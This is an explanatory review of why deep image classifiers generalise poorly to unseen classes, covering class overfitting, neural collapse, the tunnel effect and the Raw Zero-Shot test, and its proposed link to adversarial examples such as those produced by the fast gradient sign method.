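# Poor generalisation of deep networks to unseen classes and its connection to adversarial fragility

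## What are unseen classes and adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category, or class, from a fixed list. The leading classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure uses labelled pictures to tune the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. These networks are usually very accurate on new pictures of the classes they learned, but they often do badly with unseen classes, which have no labelled images in the training set. They also misclassify adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, deliberately chosen changes, often too small for a person to notice.

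*Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) points out that most research treats these failures separately. *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas, 2022) proposes that training biases a network towards the classes and data in its training set, and that this bias causes both failures.

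### How a classifier reaches an answer

In a typical classifier, the body of the network first turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features, which the network then uses to choose a class. A feature may or may not track something a person could name, such as stripes. All the features at one layer form that layer's representation. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last representation before the output has 2,048 features.

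A final linear layer then computes one score for each of the $K$ seen classes, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, write out the standard form:

$$s = W\phi(x) + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of class $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and $W$ and $b$ hold the parameters of the final layer.

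Suppose the seen classes are cat, dog and ship, and a classifier gives an image the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "cat". The whole vector of probabilities is the image's soft label.

Now suppose the image shows a teapot. The probabilities still sum to one over cat, dog and ship, because the list has no entry for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same soft label as 2, 1 and 0. An image that matches every seen class poorly can therefore still get a fairly high probability for cat. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows real cases from a network with a thousand classes, which labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark".

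Bendale and Boult found that having a classifier refuse to answer whenever its highest probability is low helps only somewhat, because only a small fraction of images from unknown classes receive low probabilities. The problem is worst when an unseen class resembles a seen one. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes such cases as a neglected failure, in which the classifier accepts an unknown input as a known class with high confidence.

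### New images and new classes

Classifiers are usually judged by their accuracy on new images from the classes they were trained on. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including frog, ship and truck. A network trained on all ten generalises in this sense if it correctly labels new photographs of trucks. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024) calls this "weak generalization". Generalising to an unseen class is harder. A network trained on only the other nine classes must have features that still describe trucks usefully.

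Dyballa and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that learns to tell stags from polar bears. The stags appear against foliage and the polar bears against snow, so the network can classify them accurately using only background features, even in new photographs. The same network would confuse reindeer with grizzly bears when their backgrounds are alike. A network that had also learned features for antlers, hooves and claws could tell the new animals apart.

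The background-only network is an example of class overfitting, because it has learned what separates the seen classes instead of what would describe unseen ones. In ordinary overfitting, a network fits accidental details of individual training images, which reduces its accuracy on the standard test set. Class overfitting may not reduce that accuracy, because the standard test set contains the same classes as the training set.

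### Four tests of unseen classes

Researchers test generalisation to unseen classes in four main ways, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

Separation tests measure whether images of different unseen classes occupy different regions of the feature space. Dyballa and colleagues trained networks further on 15 classes from the CIFAR-100 image dataset and held back five kinds of flower. They then ran the flower images through each network and used a clustering algorithm to sort the feature vectors into five groups without labels. The score is the normalised mutual information between these groups and the true kinds of flower, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Because the method needs only feature vectors, it works at any layer of the network.

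In few-shot learning, the tester supplies a few labelled examples of each new class. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) averages the feature vectors of each class's examples into a prototype, then assigns every other image to the class with the nearest prototype. A linear probe instead keeps the features fixed and fits a new linear layer to labelled images of the new classes. Labels make the task easier than clustering because they show which features matter for the new classes. A network can therefore do well with a linear probe even if its features for unseen classes don't form clear clusters.

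Rejection, or open-set recognition, needs only a decision between "known" and "unknown". The classifier computes a score for how unfamiliar an image is, for instance from its highest softmax probability, and rejects the image if the score passes a threshold. Researchers often summarise the result over all thresholds as the AUROC, which equals the chance that a random image from an unseen class gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random image from a seen class. Random guessing gives 50%. A network can do well on this task even if it represents the unseen classes poorly. For example, it could give teapots and giraffes nearly identical features and still reject them all, as long as those features were far from those of every seen class.

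Naming an unseen class without any labelled example requires information from outside the images. This is zero-shot learning. In the set-up of *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025), the seen and unseen classes have no member in common, but every class in both sets has a vector of human-defined attributes. Word vectors or written descriptions can take the place of attributes. Many methods learn a matrix $V$ that scores how well an image fits a class description $a_y$,

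$$F(x, y) = \phi(x)^{\top} V a_y,$$

and choose the class with the highest score. If the candidates are all unseen classes, the task is easier than in the generalised version, where the classifier must also consider every seen class.

All four tests depend on the classes being truly unseen. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) found in *Zero-Shot Learning* that some published results broke this condition, because the features came from a network already trained on the test classes. Dyballa and colleagues chose flowers because their networks had first been trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection in which the researchers found no flower species. The condition is harder to check for a model such as CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and text, because a class missing from a labelled dataset may still have appeared in those pairs.

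Kotyan and colleagues devised Raw Zero-Shot, a test that examines the soft labels a classifier gives to a class left out of its training. The test supplies no attributes or text.

### Adversarial examples

Unseen classes are new objects. An adversarial example shows an object the classifier already knows, with a perturbation $\delta$ added to the pixels. The attacker looks for the perturbation that does most damage within a size limit $\varepsilon$. Damage here means loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct class $y$. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the attacker's problem is

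$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this form central in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. To measure robustness under it, researchers fix $\varepsilon$, attack every test image and count the errors. The original definition, given by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, is based on the smallest perturbation that makes the network output a chosen wrong class. Researchers who follow it report a distance instead of an error rate.

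The bars in $\|\delta\|$ stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. Two common norms are L2, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is ordinary distance, and L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel. In an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white has a size of 1 under both norms, so it is the larger perturbation under L-infinity but the smaller one under L2. Robustness, meaning resistance to adversarial examples, is therefore well defined only for a stated norm and $\varepsilon$.

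To find a damaging perturbation, most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the pixel grows brighter. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

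$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the size limit.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it tells 7s from 3s by multiplying each of 784 pixels by a weight and adding up the results, with a positive total meaning "7". Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a certain 7 scores +2, which gives "7" a probability of 88%. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.1, and lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.005, so all 784 lower it by 3.92, to −1.92, and the probability of "7" falls to 13%. (This ignores the fact that fully black pixels can't be made darker and fully white ones can't be made lighter.) If the attacker had chosen each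 direction at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.14.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after a perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, although people can still read digits altered by that much. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while chosen perturbations with about one-sixteenth of that average pixel change reduced accuracy to zero.

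Goodfellow and colleagues went on to argue that deep networks are fragile because they, too, behave almost linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that account, reporting that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The argument that many small changes add up holds for linear classifiers, but it does not settle why deep networks fail.

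Adversarial training defends a network against attacks by using them during training. At each step, an attack alters the training images, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as minimising the average worst-case loss, $\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$.

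### Two meanings of "transferability"

The literature uses "transferability" for two phenomena. One is adversarial transfer, in which an attacker alters an image to fool a source network and the same image also fools a target network that was not used to make it. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon use the word in this sense in *Uncovering Universal Features*. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed the effect in the paper that introduced adversarial examples.

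In feature transfer, the features that a network learned on seen classes also help it with unseen classes or a new task. Kotyan and colleagues call this "transferability of features". It benefits users, whereas adversarial transfer is a security problem because it lets an attacker fool a network without access to its parameters.

### The claim in three parts

The proposed connection between unseen classes and adversarial examples combines three statements, each of which needs its own evidence.

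*Networks overfit to their classes.* Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki suggested in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2019), an earlier version of their study, that deeper networks trade representation quality for accuracy. Tests on unseen classes are directly relevant to this suggestion.

*Adversarial transfer is evidence of class overfitting.* If separately trained networks fail on the same altered image, they may all rely on the same peculiarities of their shared classes and data. Szegedy and colleagues instead concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model" or to one selection of training images. But this doesn't rule out class overfitting, because networks trained on different images of the same ten classes could still share it.

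The strongest of the three claims is that *both failures have the same cause*. Kotyan and colleagues call this cause "Dataset Bias" and offer it as a hypothesis to explain their results. In Kyushu University's *Breaking AIs to make them better* (2022), Vargas describes the practical hope behind it, that understanding how networks process unknown classes would help explain why slight modifications break them. However, networks could overfit to their classes and be fragile for unrelated reasons, and the two weaknesses could even rise and fall together because a third factor, such as network depth, affects both.

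## How well do networks handle classes they were not trained on?

Networks trained on a fixed list of classes usually keep much of the information needed to tell new classes apart, but it may make up only a small part of their representation. The measured drop in performance on new classes is therefore large in some tests and small in others. It tends to be worst in networks trained on a few classes of small images, and milder in networks trained on large, varied collections.

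### Telling five kinds of flower apart

Dyballa and colleagues ran their flower test, which uses sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses, on six networks pretrained on ImageNet. Five are vision transformers or close relatives, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. The sixth, ConvNeXt V2, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, each network on 15 other CIFAR-100 classes for 500 epochs, or passes through the training images, and repeated this three times with different random seeds.

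They scored the features at every layer and reported each network's best layer. Their clustering algorithm was k-means, which puts each feature vector in the group whose centre is nearest. For groups $A$ and true classes $B$, the formula for normalised mutual information (NMI) is:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(A,B) = \frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)}$$

The entropies $H(A)$ and $H(B)$ measure the uncertainty about a random image's group and class. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing the group reduces the uncertainty about the class. Suppose the five flowers are equally common and k-means returns five equal groups, each dominated by a different flower. If the dominant flower makes up 94% of its group and the other four share the rest evenly, NMI is 0.81. At 60% it is 0.24, and at 35% it is 0.04. With random sorting, each flower would make up 20% of every group and NMI would be zero.

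The table gives the results of Dyballa and colleagues on CIFAR-100, with the accuracy of linear probes for comparison.

| Network | Accuracy, seen classes | NMI, seen | NMI, unseen | Linear probe, seen | Linear probe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Swin | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| PViT | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| CvT | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
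| PoolFormer | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The networks nearly fail on the flowers when measured by NMI, but do fairly well when measured by linear probes. The probes learned from 500 labelled flower images and then classified 360 others, a task on which guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

The two measures differ because k-means weights all features equally, whereas a linear probe can give most of them no weight. Imagine a network with two features. One measures petal shape and equals 0 for tulips and 1 for roses. The other measures background brightness and equals 0 or 10, equally often for both flowers. The squared distance is 1 between a tulip and a rose on the same background, and 100 between two tulips on different backgrounds. K-means therefore groups the images by background, and its NMI with the true classes is zero.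 A linear probe gives brightness no weight and classifies every image correctly.

The flower results are consistent with this. The networks still computed features that distinguish a tulip from a rose, but other differences between the images dominated the distances. Some of the useful features probably come from training on ImageNet, which covers a thousand classes, so the probe scores don't show what a network would learn from 15 classes alone.

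Part of the gap in NMI may exist because five kinds of flower look more alike than 15 classes drawn from the rest of CIFAR-100, which would make them harder for any network to cluster. Training on the flowers and holding out other classes would have separated this effect from the effect of training, but Dyballa and colleagues used only one split.

They also computed a third score, the fraction of an image's nearest neighbours that share its class. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.36 for unseen classes and from 0.13 to 0.20 for seen ones, which reverses the NMI result. Chance gives about 0.20 with five classes but about 0.07 with 15 equal classes, so this score is a poor guide to the gap between seen and unseen classes. It is more useful for comparing layers, where it agreed well with NMI.

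The best layer varied between architectures. ViT separated the flowers best in the first third of its layers, and Swin did so only at its final stage. For most networks, the layer that worked best on one dataset also worked best on another.

The measurements taken during fine-tuning are the most relevant to class overfitting. As accuracy rose, the networks generally got better at separating the seen classes, but their separation of the unseen classes often levelled off, and in most networks it fell at least once. A developer who monitored only accuracy on the standard test set would have seen steady progress.

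### Telling five calligraphers apart

Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker also ran the test on Chinese calligraphy, where each class is an artist and the network must identify who drew a character. In *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification* (2024), they fine-tuned seven networks on 15 calligraphers and held out another five. NMI ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 for the seen calligraphers and from 0.62 to 0.79 for the unseen ones.

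This gap is much smaller than the one for flowers. All the calligraphers work in ink on paper and use the same kinds of stroke, so features that distinguish 15 of them are likely to help distinguish five more. The gap evidently depends on both the network and how closely the new classes resemble the old ones.

Accuracy on the seen classes was again a poor predictor of performance on unseen ones. CvT, PoolFormer and ConvNeXt V2 all reached 99% accuracy, but their NMI scores for unseen calligraphers were 0.67, 0.79 and 0.63. However, because the accuracies were so close to the maximum, a moderate relationship between accuracy and NMI would have been hard to detect.

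### Supervision collapse

A network can lower its training loss by giving all images of a class nearly the same features. Differences between buses do not help it classify an image as a bus, although they might help it recognise a new class. *CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) introduced the term "supervision collapse" for the loss of information that the training labels do not require.

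Meta-Dataset is a few-shot benchmark that provides 712 ImageNet classes for training and holds out others. Prototypical Networks, a few-shot method that assigns an image to the class whose average feature vector is nearest, reached about 50% accuracy on the held-out classes, where guessing gives about 5%. A standard classifier trained on all ImageNet classes, including the held-out ones, reached 84% when choosing among the same candidates. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of the Prototypical Network's features, because the standard classifier learned from all the labelled images of each class, while the Prototypical Network had only a few.

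A nearest-neighbour test examines the features more directly. Doersch and colleagues took 1,000 images from held-out classes, all of them devices such as screws and bassoons, and found each image's nine nearest neighbours in a pool with 130 images of every class, trained and held out. Only 34% of the images had any neighbour from their own class, while 55% had at least two from the same wrong training class. The neighbours of one screw included both a single buckeye, a kind of nut, and a pile of buckeyes. The network had apparently learned some pattern shared by all pictures of buckeyes, and the picture of the screw happened to contain it too.

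The features still performed much better than chance. In the examples that Doersch and colleagues displayed, about 5% of the neighbours belonged to the correct class, whereas random retrieval from 842 classes would give about 0.1%.

If class labels cause the loss of information, a task without them should reduce it. The researchers converted half of the training rounds into a self-supervised task, in which each image counted as its own class and the network had to match it with a cropped or recoloured copy. Afterwards, 49% of the images had at least one correct neighbour, up from 34%, and the share repeatedly matched to one wrong class fell from 55% to 43%.

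The change also raised few-shot accuracy from 50% to 69% on hand-drawn characters, but only from 52.5% to 53.7% on held-out ImageNet classes. It lowered accuracy on several datasets when features were normalised by a different method at test time. Cropping and recolouring the images without changing the task reduced accuracy almost everywhere, so the extra variety in the images does not explain the gains.

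Some of the loss occurs when a network condenses a whole image into one vector. Doersch and colleagues built a second network, the CrossTransformer, which keeps features for separate regions and compares images part by part. Without the self-supervised task, it reached 62% accuracy on held-out ImageNet classes, compared with 52% for their Prototypical Network. On types of aircraft, it reached 80%, compared with 52%. ImageNet puts all commercial aeroplanes in one class, so training on its labels does not require a network to distinguish them.

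### Better accuracy, worse features for new classes

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested the trade-off by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. They then fitted linear probes to eight other datasets, including cars, birds, food and flowers.

The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy (77.0%) but the best features for most of the other datasets. Cosine softmax, a variant, raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.9% but lowered probe accuracy on car models from 60% to 37%. Squared error reached 77.2% on ImageNet but only 15% probe accuracy on car models.

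To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how tightly each network groups its seen classes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between the features of two images from the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two feature vectors, so $R^2$ is 1 if, within each class, all feature vectors point in the same direction. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with worse transfer to other datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

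Nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied one setting of cosine softmax, its temperature, and left everything else unchanged.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation $R^2$ | Probe accuracy, cars | Probe accuracy, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

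Accuracy on seen classes rises between the first two rows, but the features become less useful beyond those classes. Between the last two rows, the features keep getting worse, and accuracy does not improve.

The one task on which greater class separation helped was relearning the ImageNet classes from a limited set of images after discarding the final layer. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that highly separated representations are "overfit" to the pretraining classes, though not to the individual training images. This is what we mean by class overfitting, and the temperature experiment is among the clearest evidence for it.

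The damage is confined to the last few layers, as networks trained with different losses had similar features in all the earlier ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset, most of the differences disappeared, and the best loss beat the standard one by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

### Neural collapse

The tightening of classes has an extreme form. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies essentially every training image correctly. Write $\mu_k$ for the average last-layer feature vector of class $k$, $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes, and $K$ for the number of classes. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies:

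- The features of all training images in a class converge to the class average $\mu_k$, so the variation within classes goes to zero.
- The centred averages $\mu_k - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. For three classes the angle is 120°, and for ten it is about 96°. No other arrangement with equal lengths and equal angles puts the classes further apart.
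- The weights that the final layer uses for class $k$ become proportional to $\mu_k - \mu_G$.
- The network's decision reduces to choosing the class whose average is nearest to the image's features.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven datasets and found this pattern throughout. Test accuracy and robustness improved over the same period.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that collapse could nevertheless be bad for new classes. In it, a network is trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes relabelled as two, animals and objects. If the trained network maps every image, including new ones, to one of two points, a classifier that uses these features can correctly name only one of the original classes at each point, so its accuracy on the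 ten classes is at most 20%.

Real networks do not reach that extreme. Hui and colleagues found that features collapse on the training images but stay clearly spread out on test images. To test a milder version of the argument, they trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of object, saved copies at several stages, and fine-tuned each copy to distinguish all eight classes. Copies with more collapse on the training images ended with lower accuracy. The same happened with a small network trained to separate odd from even handwritten digits and then fine-tuned to name each digit.

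This design limits the conclusion in two ways. The copies with more collapse had also trained for longer, so something else that changes during training could be responsible. The network had also already seen the objects in the eight classes. For example, it had trained on cats and frogs under the shared label "animal".

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that neural collapse helps with new classes. They measured collapse between two classes $P_1$ and $P_2$ by comparing the spread within the classes with the distance between their averages:

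$$V(P_1,P_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P_1)+\mathrm{Var}(P_2)}{2\,\lVert \mu(P_1)-\mu(P_2)\rVert^2}$$

If $V$ is small for new classes, a few labelled examples are enough to estimate each class average accurately, and assigning images to the nearest average works well. Galanti and colleagues proved that the expected error on $k$ new classes with $n$ examples each is at most $16(k-1)V(1+1/n)$. For five classes with five examples each, the bound is 76.8 times $V$, so it is informative only if $V$ is below about 0.013.

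The other half of their argument is about whether $V$ will be small for new classes. They treated classes as statisticians usually treat data points, as random draws from one large pool. If seen and unseen classes come from the same pool, a network that collapses many seen classes should also roughly collapse unseen ones, and the upper bound on the difference between the two shrinks as the number of seen classes grows. *Neural Collapse (2022)*, a review of this research, gives a related result, that collapse leads to small errors on new classes if there are enough seen classes and enough images of each.

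Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes, then tested them on problems with five new classes and five labelled images per class. Training on more classes produced tighter clusters for the new classes and higher accuracy across several architectures and datasets.

The results of Galanti and colleagues are compatible with those of Hui and colleagues, because the two groups varied different things. Hui and colleagues kept two broad classes and let the collapse increase. Under those labels, the loss falls when cats and frogs become indistinguishable, but the later task is to distinguish them. Galanti and colleagues increased the number of classes, and a network that must separate 60 classes needs many more features than one that separates two.

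Galanti and colleagues' measurements support this reading. Networks trained on few classes collapsed those classes most tightly, because the task was easier, and did worst on new ones. Tight clusters are a good sign only when the classes are unseen. Galanti and colleagues also got slightly better few-shot results from an earlier stage of training, which they chose partly to avoid overfitting to the source classes.

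The trade-off remains, however, when networks are trained on more classes. Kornblith and colleagues found that in networks trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, clustering the features of each class more tightly still made those features less useful for other classes.

### The tunnel effect

Kornblith and colleagues traced the problem to the last few layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) examined how far back it can extend by attaching linear probes to every layer of networks trained on small images. In VGG-19, which has 19 layers, a probe on the seventh layer already achieved at least 95% of the final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The remaining layers, which the researchers called the tunnel, mostly compressed the features. By the end, the features varied in only about ten independent directions, roughly one per class.

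The tunnel harmed performance on new classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted the probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then fell along with the number of independent directions. Adding layers to a simple network lengthened the tunnel without changing the size of the useful early part. This gives some support to Kotyan and colleagues' suggestion that deeper networks trade representation quality for accuracy.

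The number of classes affected the tunnel's length more than the number of images did. CINIC-10 has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 and several times as many images, but VGG-19 developed a tunnel of the same length on both. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel, and performance on new classes began to decline at a later layer.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked whether the effect holds outside these small datasets. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. For each network, they compared the accuracy of a probe near the output with that of the probe at the best layer, averaged over eight other datasets. In 39 networks, the probe near the output retained less than 80% of the best accuracy, which they classed as a strong tunnel.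 In 12, it retained at least 90%.

Training conditions explained much of the variation:

- The number of classes had the largest effect on the share of accuracy retained. The researchers tested it separately from the amount of data by dividing 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes.
- Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%.
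- Higher resolution also helped. In one 17-layer network the tunnel began at layer 9 with images 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide.
- The choice between a transformer and a convolutional network had the least effect, and excessive depth did some harm.

Harun and colleagues also examined widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet and found a tunnel only in ResNet-50. Kornblith and colleagues mainly used ResNet-50 to study loss functions, so the trade-off may be weaker in other ImageNet networks, although they confirmed their main findings on a second architecture, Inception v3. Experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and tiny images, are likely to exaggerate how badly networks in general represent new classes.

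### Rejecting unseen classes

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared many networks and training methods and found that networks with higher accuracy on seen classes were also better at detecting images from unseen classes. A well-trained ordinary classifier that rejected images whose highest class score was low often matched specialised methods.

This appears to conflict with the flower and calligraphy experiments, in which accuracy did not predict how well a network separated new classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offered an explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, arguing that successful rejection methods detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network that responds strongly to cats and ships responds weakly to a teapot, so the teapot can be rejected even if the network has no features that describe it.

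The hypothesis also predicts when rejection will fail. If a photograph shows a new object beside a familiar one, the familiar object produces a strong response and the classifier accepts the image. A similar error could occur when a new object shares a pattern with a seen class, as with the screw that was grouped with buckeyes. Good rejection scores are therefore weak evidence against class overfitting.

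### Training on broader data

Class labels and narrow datasets both contribute to the problem, so researchers have tried training without labels or on much more varied data. In *LAVA*, Nassar, Hayat and colleagues (2022) trained without labels. They gave clip art to an ImageNet classifier and showed cases where the nearest neighbours came from an unrelated ImageNet class that looked superficially similar. They attributed this partly to the labels, under which "bus" and "school bus" are no more alike than any other pair of classes.

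Nassar and colleagues' method starts with DINO, a self-supervised procedure that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. It then links the network's features to a language model's representation of the class names, so that related classes lie close together. They reported the best few-shot results to date on seven of Meta-Dataset's ten datasets. These results are for the whole method and do not isolate the contribution of self-supervision.

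With more data, self-supervised features can form clear clusters for classes whose labels the network never received. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained *DINOv2*, a successor to DINO, on 142 million images. On ImageNet, a linear probe on its features reached 86.5% accuracy, and copying the labels of the nearest neighbours reached 83.5%. The distances between images therefore reflected the classes well, unlike the distances between flowers in the fine-tuned networks. But the researchers had selected many of the training images for their similarity to ImageNet, so the network had already seen these kinds of object without their labels.

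CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It reached 76% accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled images, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on them. CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

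Many ImageNet classes must have appeared among those pairs, so this result says little about objects that are entirely new. Handwritten digits provide a better test, because Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. The researchers concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalisation and mostly avoids it by training on data so varied that few test images are unfamiliar.

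## How does the Raw Zero-Shot test measure a network's response to an unseen class?

Raw Zero-Shot measures whether a classifier produces consistent outputs for images of a class it never learned. It uses only the network's soft labels, whereas clustering and linear probes examine its features. Kotyan and colleagues reasoned that a network with general features should represent an unseen class as a stable mixture of seen ones. The Davies–Bouldin Metric (DBM) measures how much this mixture varies between images, and the Amalgam Metric (AM) measures how much it changes when the network also trains on the class.

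### Leaving out one class at a time

For a dataset with $N$ classes, the test has four steps:

1. Remove every image of one class from the training set.
2. Train a classifier on the other $N-1$ classes. Its soft labels have $N-1$ entries and none for the removed class.
3. Give the classifier only images of the removed class, and record the soft label of each.
4. Compute the scores, then start again with a different class removed, until every class has been left out once.

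An architecture's overall score is the average over the $N$ classes, so CIFAR-10 requires ten classifiers per architecture. Because a classifier never trains on the removed class, Kotyan and colleagues could test it on all of that class's images, including those from the standard training set. This gave them 6,000 test images per class in CIFAR-10 and 7,000 in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

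Their third dataset, Sub-ImageNet, merges 100 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as dog, fruit and snake, with about 13,500 images each. They explain in the preprint that a classifier with more classes would probably spread its probabilities more evenly, which would bias the comparison with the other datasets.

In an example from Kotyan and colleagues, a classifier that has learned only bears, zebras and birds might give a picture of a giant panda the soft label 0.60 bear, 0.39 zebra and 0.01 bird. They interpret this as the panda sharing its body shape with the bear and its markings with the zebra, and call the mixture the "Amalgam Proportion". All pandas have the same shape and markings, so pictures of them should produce similar mixtures. In Kyushu University's account, Vargas says the team expected the answers to be "wrong in the same way".

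Unlike ordinary zero-shot learning, Raw Zero-Shot gives the network no attributes of the panda. The correct name is also not among the possible answers, so the test cannot measure accuracy.

Probabilities of 0.60 for the bear and 0.39 for the zebra mean only that the bear's score is 0.43 higher than the zebra's. The panda could match both animals well or both poorly, so the 60% is not a literal share of the bear's features.

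Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that they could have used any layer. They chose the final output as a reasonable estimate of everything the network had learned. The last layers often lose information about new classes, which is called the tunnel effect and is a reason to doubt this choice. On CIFAR-10, the test reduces each image to nine probabilities that sum to one. A feature that describes pandas well but does not affect the scores for seen classes has no effect on the result.

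Two of the researchers later developed a method that avoids this problem. *Linking Robustness and Generalization* (Kotyan, Chen and Vargas, 2024) examines a network's internal features directly by analysing the neighbourhood of each image. The soft labels still matter for adversarial examples, however, because an attack succeeds only if it changes the output.

### The Davies–Bouldin Metric

DBM measures how far the soft labels of one unseen class typically lie from their average:

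$$\mathrm{DBM} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert z_j-G\rVert^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images of the unseen class, $z_j$ is the soft label of image $j$, and $G$ is the average of the $n$ soft labels. The bars denote ordinary distance. Kotyan and colleagues take a low DBM to mean that the network represents the class consistently, and therefore that its features transfer well. A high DBM means that the soft labels are scattered.

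Suppose one network gives two pandas the soft labels (0.65, 0.34, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.44, 0.01), in the order bear, zebra, bird. Another gives them (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.25, 0.74, 0.01). Both networks' labels average (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), but the first network has a DBM of 0.07 and the second 0.49.

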